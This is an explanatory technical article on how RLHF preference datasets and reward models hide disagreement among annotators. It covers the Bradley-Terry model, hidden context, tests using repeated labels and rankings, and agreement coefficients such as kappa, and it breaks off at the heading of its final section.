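# Detecting hidden annotator disagreement in RLHF preference datasets

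## Preference data, reward models and the disagreement they drop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators, usually paid workers, see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any response, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is appealing partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

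Annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better, for reasons that range from a preference for short answers to a conviction about what a machine should refuse to do. Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, and a standard reward model gives each response a single score, so neither shows whether another annotator would have chosen differently. Researchers look for this missing disagreement using agreement statistics, comparisons between annotators and groups, reward models that predict a range of scores, and repeated questions to the same person.

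### From a prompt to a trained model

Liu and colleagues work through a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

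Annotators can often indicate how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work. Anthropic, like some other developers, reduced these grades to a binary signal before training the reward model. After that reduction, the South African pair consists only of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Lambert adds that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

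To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The annotator's choice now pushes the model slightly towards answers like GPT-4's, which was up to date, written in full sentences and hedged, but the label does not record which of these qualities the annotator liked.

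Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with Direct Preference Optimization. The problem of dropped disagreement stays largely the same, because this method relies on the same statistical assumption about how people choose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgments are for, extends almost all of its argument to any method that trains on human preference data.

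Recent models learn a great deal from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, as well as from human preferences. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is unusually specific about where the preferences are used. The company trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, its own public preference dataset; part of the votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of competing models; and some newly collected human preferences. It used this reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside the checkable tasks, and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end.

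Other developers disclose less. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's book, the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown, and Lambert says in a lecture that frontier laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive moat. Some teams collect no human preference data themselves. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model, so any human choices behind that model affect the training only indirectly.

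### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, a function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

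Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(x,A) − r(x,B) is the margin. A margin of zero means A and B are equally likely to be preferred, and a large positive margin means A is nearly always preferred. The probabilities depend only on the margin, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With n pairs, and with w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one, it minimises the loss

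$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair whose two responses score equally adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. This falls to about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Now suppose that ten annotators compare GPT-4's cautious answer with a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa", that seven choose the cautious one, and that the developer keeps all ten votes as separate training examples. Writing m for the margin in favour of the cautious answer, the average loss on this pair is

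$$L(m) = -0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is σ(m) − 0.7, so the loss reaches its minimum where σ(m) = 0.7. That gives m = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A fitted margin of 0.85 can come from a divided population or from a mild preference that everybody shares. In a divided group of ten annotators, seven firmly prefer the cautious answer and three firmly prefer the short one, and each would make the same choice if asked again. If all ten instead lean slightly towards the cautious answer, each would pick it seven times out of ten. The expected votes are the same in both cases, so the loss and the fitted margin are the same too.

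The final stage of training can then magnify the margin. Liu and colleagues write its objective as the expected score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of distance from the earlier model. For a margin m, the exact solution multiplies the earlier model's odds between two responses by e^(m/τ). If the earlier model was equally likely to write either answer and τ is 1, the trained model gives the cautious one 70% of the time, matching the vote. If τ is 0.1, the odds become (7/3)^10, about 4,800 to 1, and the short answer almost disappears even though three in ten annotators preferred it. Real training runs don't reach the exact solution, but they move the model in this direction.

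### Where the disagreement goes

The developer in the example kept every vote, but many datasets do not. When several annotators judge a pair, the published dataset usually contains only the majority label, the most common answer, so a vote of seven to three looks the same as a vote of ten to zero. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists majority human voting as the source of the labels in HelpSteer3, one of the datasets used for Nemotron's reward model.

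Dropping the three dissenting votes also changes what the reward model learns. The slope of the loss becomes σ(m) − 1, which is negative for every margin m, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, and only other pairs or an explicit penalty on large scores limit the margin. A soft label avoids this by keeping the share of annotators who chose each response, here 0.7 for the majority's choice, so the loss is again lowest at a margin of 0.85.

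Even a soft label leaves out who voted which way. If the same three people also chose the shorter response on every other pair, a stable preference for brevity would explain their votes well, but nobody can check this once the developer has dropped the annotators' identities. Datasets with a single annotator per pair have no votes to combine, so the missing identities alone hide the disagreement. One person chooses a long answer to one prompt, another chooses a short answer to a similar prompt, and the reward model, which uses the same parameters for both, learns a preference somewhere in between. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets have either one annotator or one consensus label per example. They ask dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, as the builders of HelpSteer2 did after first publishing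 only mean scores.

Some current reward models do not use the Bradley-Terry loss. Nemotron's is a generative reward model, which generates written reasoning about the two responses before scoring them, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. However, changing the architecture does not recover the lost votes. NVIDIA trained the Nano version by comparing its predicted ranking and scores with a single "ground-truth" ranking and score for each pair. The later model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can evaluate a pair separately under several written principles, but RLHF uses only its overall scores.

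### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term "hidden context" for any information that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model as input. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, since developers pool everyone's choices anonymously. The criterion for judging can also be hidden. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data has no input indicating which criterion they used. The definition also includes passing circumstances, such as the day of the week, and human error.

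In their hypothetical example, a company builds a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while the poorer students lose information they rely on to see how they could afford college.

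The fitted reward can favour the response with the lower average benefit. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income and the rest are low-income students, and that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income customer's benefit by 1 unit and raises each student's by 20. The average effect of the mention is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But four votes in five go against it, so the fitted margin is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in favour of leaving the grant out. A comparison records which response a person prefers, but not how much the choice affects them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case.

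They also prove that the standard method, which fits scores under the Bradley-Terry model, instead ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs and freedom to assign any scores. A response's Borda count, a term from voting theory, is its average probability of beating the other responses across the mix of hidden contexts.

Developers have finite data and do not draw pairs uniformly, so a real reward model can only approximate this ranking. The theorem still shows that a developer who pools annotators' choices is using a voting rule, whether or not anyone intended to. To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response.

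### Four explanations of a split vote

Take the vote of seven to three on the two Ramaphosa answers again.

- Taste would explain it if three of the annotators simply like short answers and seven like fuller ones, and neither group thinks the other wrong.
- It would be a value conflict if the seven believe that an assistant ought to warn people about stale information, and the three believe that it ought not to lecture someone who asked a plain question.
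- A difference of interpretation could produce the same count if the instructions asked for the more "helpful" response and some annotators read that as brief, others as thorough.
- Or the three votes may be label noise: a slip of the mouse, a tired worker, somebody who saw no difference and clicked at random.

How a developer should respond to a split among annotators depends on its cause. If the split reflects taste, the model can adapt its length and format to the user. Personalisation resolves value conflicts less easily, because annotators may disagree about what the model should do for anyone. More votes would only measure that split more precisely, so somebody has to decide whose view the model follows. The choice of annotators is already part of that decision, which is why Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey and want the pool to reflect the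 population that the model will serve. If annotators interpreted the task differently, the natural remedy is clearer instructions or, where the prompt itself is ambiguous, a model that asks what the user meant. Noise calls for extra votes, better attention checks, or the removal of careless annotators.

These explanations for disagreement are not cleanly separate. Xu and colleagues divide disagreement into errors that better training and guidelines can reduce and legitimate variation that nobody should try to eliminate. They place differences of interpretation in both groups, counting a misunderstood instruction as an error and an ambiguous task as a source of legitimate variation. Later research has used several tests to try to separate the explanations, with mixed success.

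A wrong diagnosis does more harm in some cases than in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random disturbance to every response, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit. Such noise is fairly harmless, given enough data. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition, because the hidden context raises the value of one response for some people and lowers it for others. A developer who treats this split as noise and takes the majority label removes the only evidence of the students who needed the grant.

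Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The flips are corrections if those annotators were careless, but if some of them were torn between considerations that the others overlooked, the filter also removed real disagreement.

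## What each kind of annotation record can reveal

The seven-to-three vote on the Ramaphosa answers could have come from annotators who all lean the same way or from annotators who are firmly divided. In world 1, every annotator picks the cautious answer, A, with probability 0.7 each time. In world 2, 70% of annotators always pick A and the other 30% always pick the short answer, B.

Whether a developer can tell these worlds apart depends on what the dataset records about each vote. Besides detecting lasting disagreement, a developer might want to identify the groups by learning how many there are, how large they are and what each one prefers. Or they might want to find the response with the highest average utility, the benefit averaged over everyone, which depends on how much each person cares. A record that is good enough to detect disagreement can still be useless for working out that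 average.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose a developer draws ten annotators at random from a large population. In both worlds, each annotator independently has a 70% chance of voting for A, so the number of votes for A follows the same binomial distribution. With a thousand annotators, the developer could estimate the 70% more precisely but still couldn't tell which world the votes came from. A split vote therefore does not prove lasting disagreement, however many people take part.

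| What the dataset records | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label on the pair | A in 70% of cases | A in 70% of cases |
| Labels from ten different people on the pair | Seven to three in 27% of cases | Seven to three in 27% of cases |
| Two labels from one person on the pair | The labels differ in 42% of cases | The labels never differ |
| One person's labels on 20 pairs that pose the same choice | Nearly everyone picks the cautious answer 10 to 18 times | 70% of people pick it every time, 30% never |

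Several labels per pair are still more informative than one. A single label cannot show that a pair is contested, but ten labels usually will, because all ten would favor A less than 3% of the time in either scenario.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, generalize the example into a theorem and also consider annotators who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 40% of people firmly prefer A and the other 60% toss a coin, A again gets 70% of the votes. They prove that anonymous forced choices on a single pair determine the overall split, but not how much of it comes from lasting disagreement and how much from people without a preference. Any test that uses only such votes to distinguish two populations with the same split has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores face the same ambiguity if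 they learn from the same votes.

### Repeated labels and annotator identities

A second vote from the same annotator distinguishes world 1 from world 2. In world 1, the second answer is a fresh draw, so it differs from the first 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, as often as two annotators differ from each other. In world 2, two annotators also differ 42% of the time, but each annotator gives the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two annotators differ, minus the rate at which one annotator's two answers differ, measures the lasting disagreement on a pair, as long as an annotator's two answers are independent apart from that annotator's stable leaning. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it breaks this condition.

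Repeats do not reveal how many people lack a preference. If everyone favours A on 40% of occasions and tosses a coin on the other 60% because they have no preference, each person picks A with probability 0.7 every time. This is the same as in world 1, so no number of repeats would expose the coin tosses. Annotators need a "no preference" option, but that option alone would not separate world 1 from world 2, because nobody in either world would use it.

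Saravanan and colleagues tested this in simulations. They built pairs that had matching vote splits but called for different responses: treating the disagreement as noise, personalising, or asking a further question. A rule based only on anonymous votes did little better than guessing. Adding repeats allowed it to find the pairs that called for personalisation, and adding a "no preference" option allowed it to find those that called for a question. It needed both to sort all the pairs reliably.

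Repeat annotations separate lasting disagreement from passing variation, but they don't show what causes the disagreement. An annotator who misreads the guidelines the same way every time is as consistent as one who has thought hard about what an assistant should do, so a stable answer doesn't necessarily reflect a taste or a value.

Annotator identities can serve a similar purpose without any repeats if the dataset contains several pairs that pose nearly the same choice. In the table's last row, 70% of the votes on each of the 20 pairs go to the cautious answer in both worlds, but the dissenting votes keep coming from the same people only in world 2. In a large crowd, two labels per person would be enough to notice this, because a person's answers to two such pairs would match 58% of the time in world 1 and always in world 2. Deciding which group a person belongs to takes more labels, particularly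 if people in both groups are slightly inconsistent.

This only works if people's choices follow a pattern across pairs. If everyone had a firm view on every pair, but each person's view on one pair was unrelated to their view on the next, the labels would look exactly like those of world 1, even if each label carried the annotator's name. The developer could tell the difference only by showing someone the same pair twice.

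### When anonymous votes betray a mixture

Anonymous votes can sometimes give a divided population away if people have compared three responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between A and a third response C is the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. The margin equals the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first response beats the second. The log-odds ℓ must therefore add up:

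$$\ell(A,C) = \ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C)$$

If annotators split into two equal groups, one might score response A four points above B and B level with C, while the other scores A level with B and B four points above C. A response scored four points higher wins 98% of the time, and responses with equal scores each win half the time. Across all annotators, A therefore beats B in about 74% of votes, and B beats C equally often. A 74% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 1.05. Bradley-Terry adds the log-odds for the two comparisons and predicts 2.10 for A over C, a win rate of 89%. But both groups score A four points above C, so A actually wins 98% of the time.

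A reward model trained on these votes cannot match all three rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the standard training loss leads to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates, with more weight on the pairs that occur more often. If all three pairs are equally common, the closest model here has margins of about 1.32 between neighbouring responses. It predicts 79% where the true rate is 74%, and 93% where the true rate is 98%.

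More votes do not eliminate the error in predicted win rates when the true rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the average error was still 6.6 percentage points in that case, but fell to 2.8 points when the true rates followed the model.

#### Divided populations that pass the test

A population can be deeply divided and still fit the Bradley-Terry model. If two equal groups have exactly opposite scores, the votes on every pair split 50–50, as they would if nobody had a preference. The log-odds are then all zero, so they add up across pairs as the model requires.

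World 2, where pooled votes hide the division between annotators, extends to any number of responses. Suppose each person has a fixed ranking of all the responses, and the rankings vary across the population according to the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. The model fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then fills each later place the same way from the responses that remain. The pooled votes on every pair then follow Bradley-Terry exactly, even though each person always votes the same way on a given pair. Passing the log-odds test is therefore no evidence that annotators agree.

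Pukdee and colleagues show that win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when each response can be given a positive number such that the odds of one response beating another always equal the ratio of their numbers. This holds if the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt. Conversely, any win rates that fit Bradley-Terry could have come from a dataset with this independence. The condition concerns only the pooled rates, so the annotators need not be alike.

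#### Why the test is hard to use

The test requires vote shares for all three pairs that three responses form, so it can't be run on a dataset with only two responses per prompt. The major public datasets have only one label per example, so they don't provide a vote share for even one pair. The number of votes also matters, because the nine-point gap in the example is a little under three times its standard error with 100 votes on each pair, but smaller than its standard error with ten.

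LMArena avoids part of this problem if the items being compared are whole models, since many users compare the same models. But the prompts change from one vote to the next, so a misfit might only mean that some models are better at code and others at prose.

Other causes can produce a misfit. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning methods, note that human preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different quality decides each comparison. One person with such preferences is enough to violate Bradley-Terry. Pukdee and colleagues note that if developers build a pair by having someone edit the worse response into the better one, the two are no longer independent, and the model may not fit.

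Careless clicking also breaks the rule. Suppose all annotators agree that A is two points better than B and B is two points better than C, but each clicks at random 10% of the time. A then beats B, and B beats C, in 84% of votes, so Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C in 97% of votes, but it actually does so in 93%. A failed test shows that one set of scores cannot explain the votes, but a developer would need other evidence to conclude that the annotators are divided.

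### Identifying the groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) studied what it takes to identify hidden groups of annotators, in a paper on Direct Preference Optimization whose subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". According to Raheja and Pochhi, who list the paper under a different author, it shows that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives a weaker summary, in which binary labels are insufficient only when there is no additional structure.

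Rankings can reveal disagreement that pairwise votes miss because each ranking links several comparisons by one person, even if that person's identity isn't recorded. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so pairwise votes look like indifference. But indifferent people would produce all six possible orders equally often, and here only two appear.

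Rankings still cannot generally distinguish lasting differences between people from randomness in each person's answers. One population might consist of people with fixed rankings that vary between them according to Plackett-Luce, and another of identical people who each draw a new ranking from the same model every time they are asked. One ranking per person would look the same in both populations. Saravanan and colleagues explain that the result of Chidambaram and colleagues concerns the structure of lasting differences within a model that already assumes them, while repeated labels show whether such differences exist.

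A toy experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that modeling additional structure can reveal disagreement even when annotator identities are missing. The experiment simulated two annotators who judged coffee by its temperature, one preferring it iced and the other hot. For each comparison, a randomly selected annotator chose between two coffees at random temperatures. The dataset contained the temperatures and the choice, but not who made it. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. A mixture model that assumed two annotators recovered the preferences of both.

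This success is compatible with the impossibility result because the mixture model started with the right number of groups and the right rule for how each annotator chooses. All the coffees also lay on a single temperature scale, so every comparison helped to estimate the same two curves. Even with these advantages, no model could have separated the two annotators if they had judged equally often and had exactly opposite scores, because every choice would have had a 50/50 chance of going either way.

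Dumoulin and colleagues had less success with language. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and collected preferences on 32,768 pairs. The method that assumes a single annotator produced many medium-length sentences, a compromise like the lukewarm coffee. The mixture method, which had worked for coffee, failed to separate the two annotators' preferences. The researchers call discovering annotator groups a difficult open problem, and suggest that developers could record an identifier for each annotator, or traits such as age and location if these predict people's preferences.

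Real preference data resemble the sentence experiment far more than the coffee one, because nobody knows the number of groups in advance and responses differ in many ways at once. The coffee result shows that identification is possible without annotator identities under the right assumptions, but gives little reason to expect it from an ordinary preference dataset.

### Recovering average utility

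Even an exact vote share does not reveal which response has the higher average utility, because a minority with strong preferences can be outvoted, as in the Pell Grant case. Suppose the scores measure benefit. In one population, 70% of people score B one point above A, and 30% score A four points above B. A is better on average, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points, but 27% of the larger group and 98% of the smaller one vote for A, which comes to 48% of all votes. A second population, in which everyone scores B about 0.07 points above A, would produce the same 48%, although B is the better response for that population. If each person votes once, adding voters makes the estimate of the vote share more precise but does not help distinguish the two populations.

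Strong preferences count for too little in a pooled vote because the logistic function is curved. A margin of 1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while a margin of 4 raises it to 98%, which is only about twice the increase for four times the margin. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) also proves that no method can learn the expected reward from anonymous preferences, in line with the earlier result of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

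Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the consequences can be. In their model each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model whose margins are β times the differences in utility. A larger β means that people follow their preferences more reliably. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for the worst possible population. If each user makes a single comparison, then even with unlimited users every method has a distortion of at least

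$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With β = 4, which means the strongest possible preference wins 98% of the time, this is about 2.07, so for some population the method delivers less than half of the available average utility.

Nash learning from human feedback aims for a model whose responses hold up in head-to-head votes against those of any rival. Its worst case matches this limit for large β. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to an earlier version.

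The limit for one comparison per user applies to every method. For users who make two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for voting rules that meet a version of the Condorcet loser criterion, which roughly means avoiding any option that loses to all the others head to head. This result covers standard RLHF and Nash learning, so the limit still applies to them when each user makes more comparisons. A method that used the links between one person's answers might do better.

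Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank language models by average utility. They have each user compare the same two models on the same task d times. The share of comparisons a model wins shows how strongly that user prefers it on that task, and averaging over users gives the ranking. The required d depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

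A simple method is to estimate each user's margin by maximum likelihood, cut off estimates outside the possible range, and take the mean. This can require a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ². The cut-off removes overestimates of the strongest preferences but keeps the underestimates, which leaves a bias of order 1/√d that adding users does not remove. Aiyer and Shao give better estimators, for which the number of repeats grows only as log(1/Δ), and prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Resolving a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1 could take 100 times as many repeats with the simple method, but only about twice as many with the better ones.

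One of their estimators is simple enough to write down. If a model wins W of the d comparisons, it estimates the margin as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad H_0 = 0$$

The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true log-odds, and the error from the missing terms shrinks exponentially as d grows. Strong preferences need more repeats to estimate accurately. With ten repeats (d = 10), a true margin of 1 is estimated at 0.99 on average, but a true margin of 4 is estimated at only 2.7. The developer also still needs many users, because the number of user-task combinations this estimator requires grows roughly as 1/Δ².

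Repeated labels from the same person measure the strength of a preference only because people's answers vary. In world 2, answers never vary, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone who badly needs it both pick A every time. Two labels per person are enough to detect the disagreement, but even a thousand would give no information about average utility. Aiyer and Shao avoid this case by assuming that everyone chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with a known β, and that repeated answers are independent.

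Existing data fall well short of what these methods need. Aiyer and Shao note that LMArena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That averages fewer than three votes per user, counting all of a user's votes and not just repeats of the same comparison.

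## Agreement between annotators in the major datasets

Few preference datasets contain repeated votes from one person on the same pair, but several contain votes from different people on the same pair. Their builders usually report agreement between those people as a single number. One popular coefficient ranges from 0.268 to 0.890 across the major datasets, and much of that variation comes from how each team collected, selected and compared the votes.

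### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is how often two annotators who judged the same two responses chose the same one. The ten people who split seven to three over the Ramaphosa answers form 45 pairs. Both people chose the cautious answer in 21 pairs and the short one in 3, so agreement is 24/45, or 53%, well below the 70% of annotators who chose the cautious answer.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two annotators, allows for this:

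$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that would result if both annotators labelled at random but kept their usual label frequencies. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. Then p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

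Kappa can be much lower for the same percent agreement if one label is far more common than the other. Two annotators who each call 90% of responses harmless would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17, compared with 0.70 if the labels were balanced. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem, because the better response is about as likely to come first as second. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a preference for the second response in 41.6% of their pairs and for the first in 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to a tie. For balanced choices between two responses, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of pairs on which the annotators agree.

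Neither the agreement rate nor kappa gives the share of contested pairs. Agreement would be 70% if the population split 82 to 18 on every pair, but also if everyone agreed on 40% of the pairs and the population split evenly on the other 60%. Kappa would be 0.4 in both cases, although only the second has pairs with no majority.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, an NVIDIA dataset, gave each pair a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Quadratically weighted kappa suits such scales because large disagreements count for more than small ones:

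$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is how often one annotator gives score i and the other gives score j, and E_ij is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement between −3 and 3 adds 36, while one between −1 and 1 adds only 4. But a disagreement between 1 and 3 also adds 4, even though both annotators prefer the second response.

This can make the coefficient a misleading guide to which pairs are contested. Suppose two annotators both answer 2 on 30% of pairs and both answer −2 on another 30%. On the remaining 40%, one answers 1 and the other −1, with each annotator taking each side half the time. They prefer opposite responses on 40% of pairs, yet their weighted kappa is 1 − 1.6/5.6, or 0.71. Now suppose two other annotators always prefer the same response, but one always calls it slightly better and the other much better, with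 each giving the stronger rating half the time. If they prefer the first and second responses equally often, their weighted kappa is 1 − 4/10, or 0.60, which is lower than that of the first two even though they never disagree about which response is better.

Weighted kappa also depends on how much of the scale people use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The multilingual annotators gave milder scores, with a standard deviation of 1.70 after averaging, compared with 2.04 for the general prompts. A rough calculation from these numbers puts the average squared difference between two annotators at about 0.9 in both subsets. The multilingual annotators may therefore disagree no more than the others, and their kappa may be lower because their scores vary less. The two groups came from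 different companies, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the one handling the general prompts may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

Krippendorff's alpha takes the same approach for any number of annotators:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average distance between labels that different people gave to the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For example, the distance between two categorical labels can be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and the distance between two scores can be their squared difference. If two annotators use the labels about equally often and judge many items, alpha and the matching version of kappa are nearly equal.

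In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose weighted kappa over alpha because they had about 1,000 annotators, few of whom had judged a common set of samples. Alpha can also handle limited overlap, since it only needs items with at least two labels. Using alpha would have done little to solve the main problem, which is that any coefficient depends on the options annotators were given and the votes the dataset's builders kept.

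### Ties, rating scales and panel size

Suppose two annotators always agree on half of the pairs and see no difference between the responses in the other half. If they must choose, each picks at random in the second half, and they agree on 75% of all pairs. If they can declare a tie and do so whenever they see no difference, they agree on 100%.

Annotators probably use the tie option inconsistently, which makes agreement depend on how ties are counted. If two annotators see no difference in the same half of the comparisons and agree on the rest, their opinions match completely. But if each independently declares a tie on half of the comparisons where they see no difference and picks a response at random on the others, agreement is 69% when ties count as a third answer. It is 90% when the researcher drops every comparison in which either annotator declared a tie. An agreement percentage therefore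 means little without the rule for ties.

Dataset builders have handled weak preferences in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make them look harder at small differences. For HH-RLHF, introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a response, but excluded comparisons with the weakest available preference. This exclusion removes many of the pairs on which a second annotator would be most likely to disagree.

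Rankings change the mix of easy and hard comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine produces 36 comparisons, including the best response against the worst, where agreement should be easier than for responses ranked next to each other.

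Some annotators rate each response separately instead of comparing the two. Subtracting one rating from the other to get a preference combines the errors in both, and a coarse scale hides small preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale and then compared the two responses directly. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

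The number of annotators matters as well. If a fraction p of the population prefers one response, a panel of k random people is unanimous with probability

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

The results for small panels are:

| Split in the population | 2 annotators | 3 annotators | 4 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 37% | 25% | 17% |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 52% | 41% | 33% |
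| 90 to 10 | 82% | 73% | 66% | 59% |

A pair that splits the population 80 to 20 looks unanimous 52% of the time with three annotators and 41% of the time with four. Larger panels miss fewer divided pairs, but they also record more accidental dissent. If everyone agrees on the better response but each annotator picks the wrong one by accident 5% of the time, a panel of three has a dissenter on 14% of pairs, a panel of four on 19%, and a panel of ten on 40%. The share of pairs with a dissenter grows with panel size whether the dissent is real or accidental, whereas the expected percent agreement between two annotators stays the same.

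### The published figures

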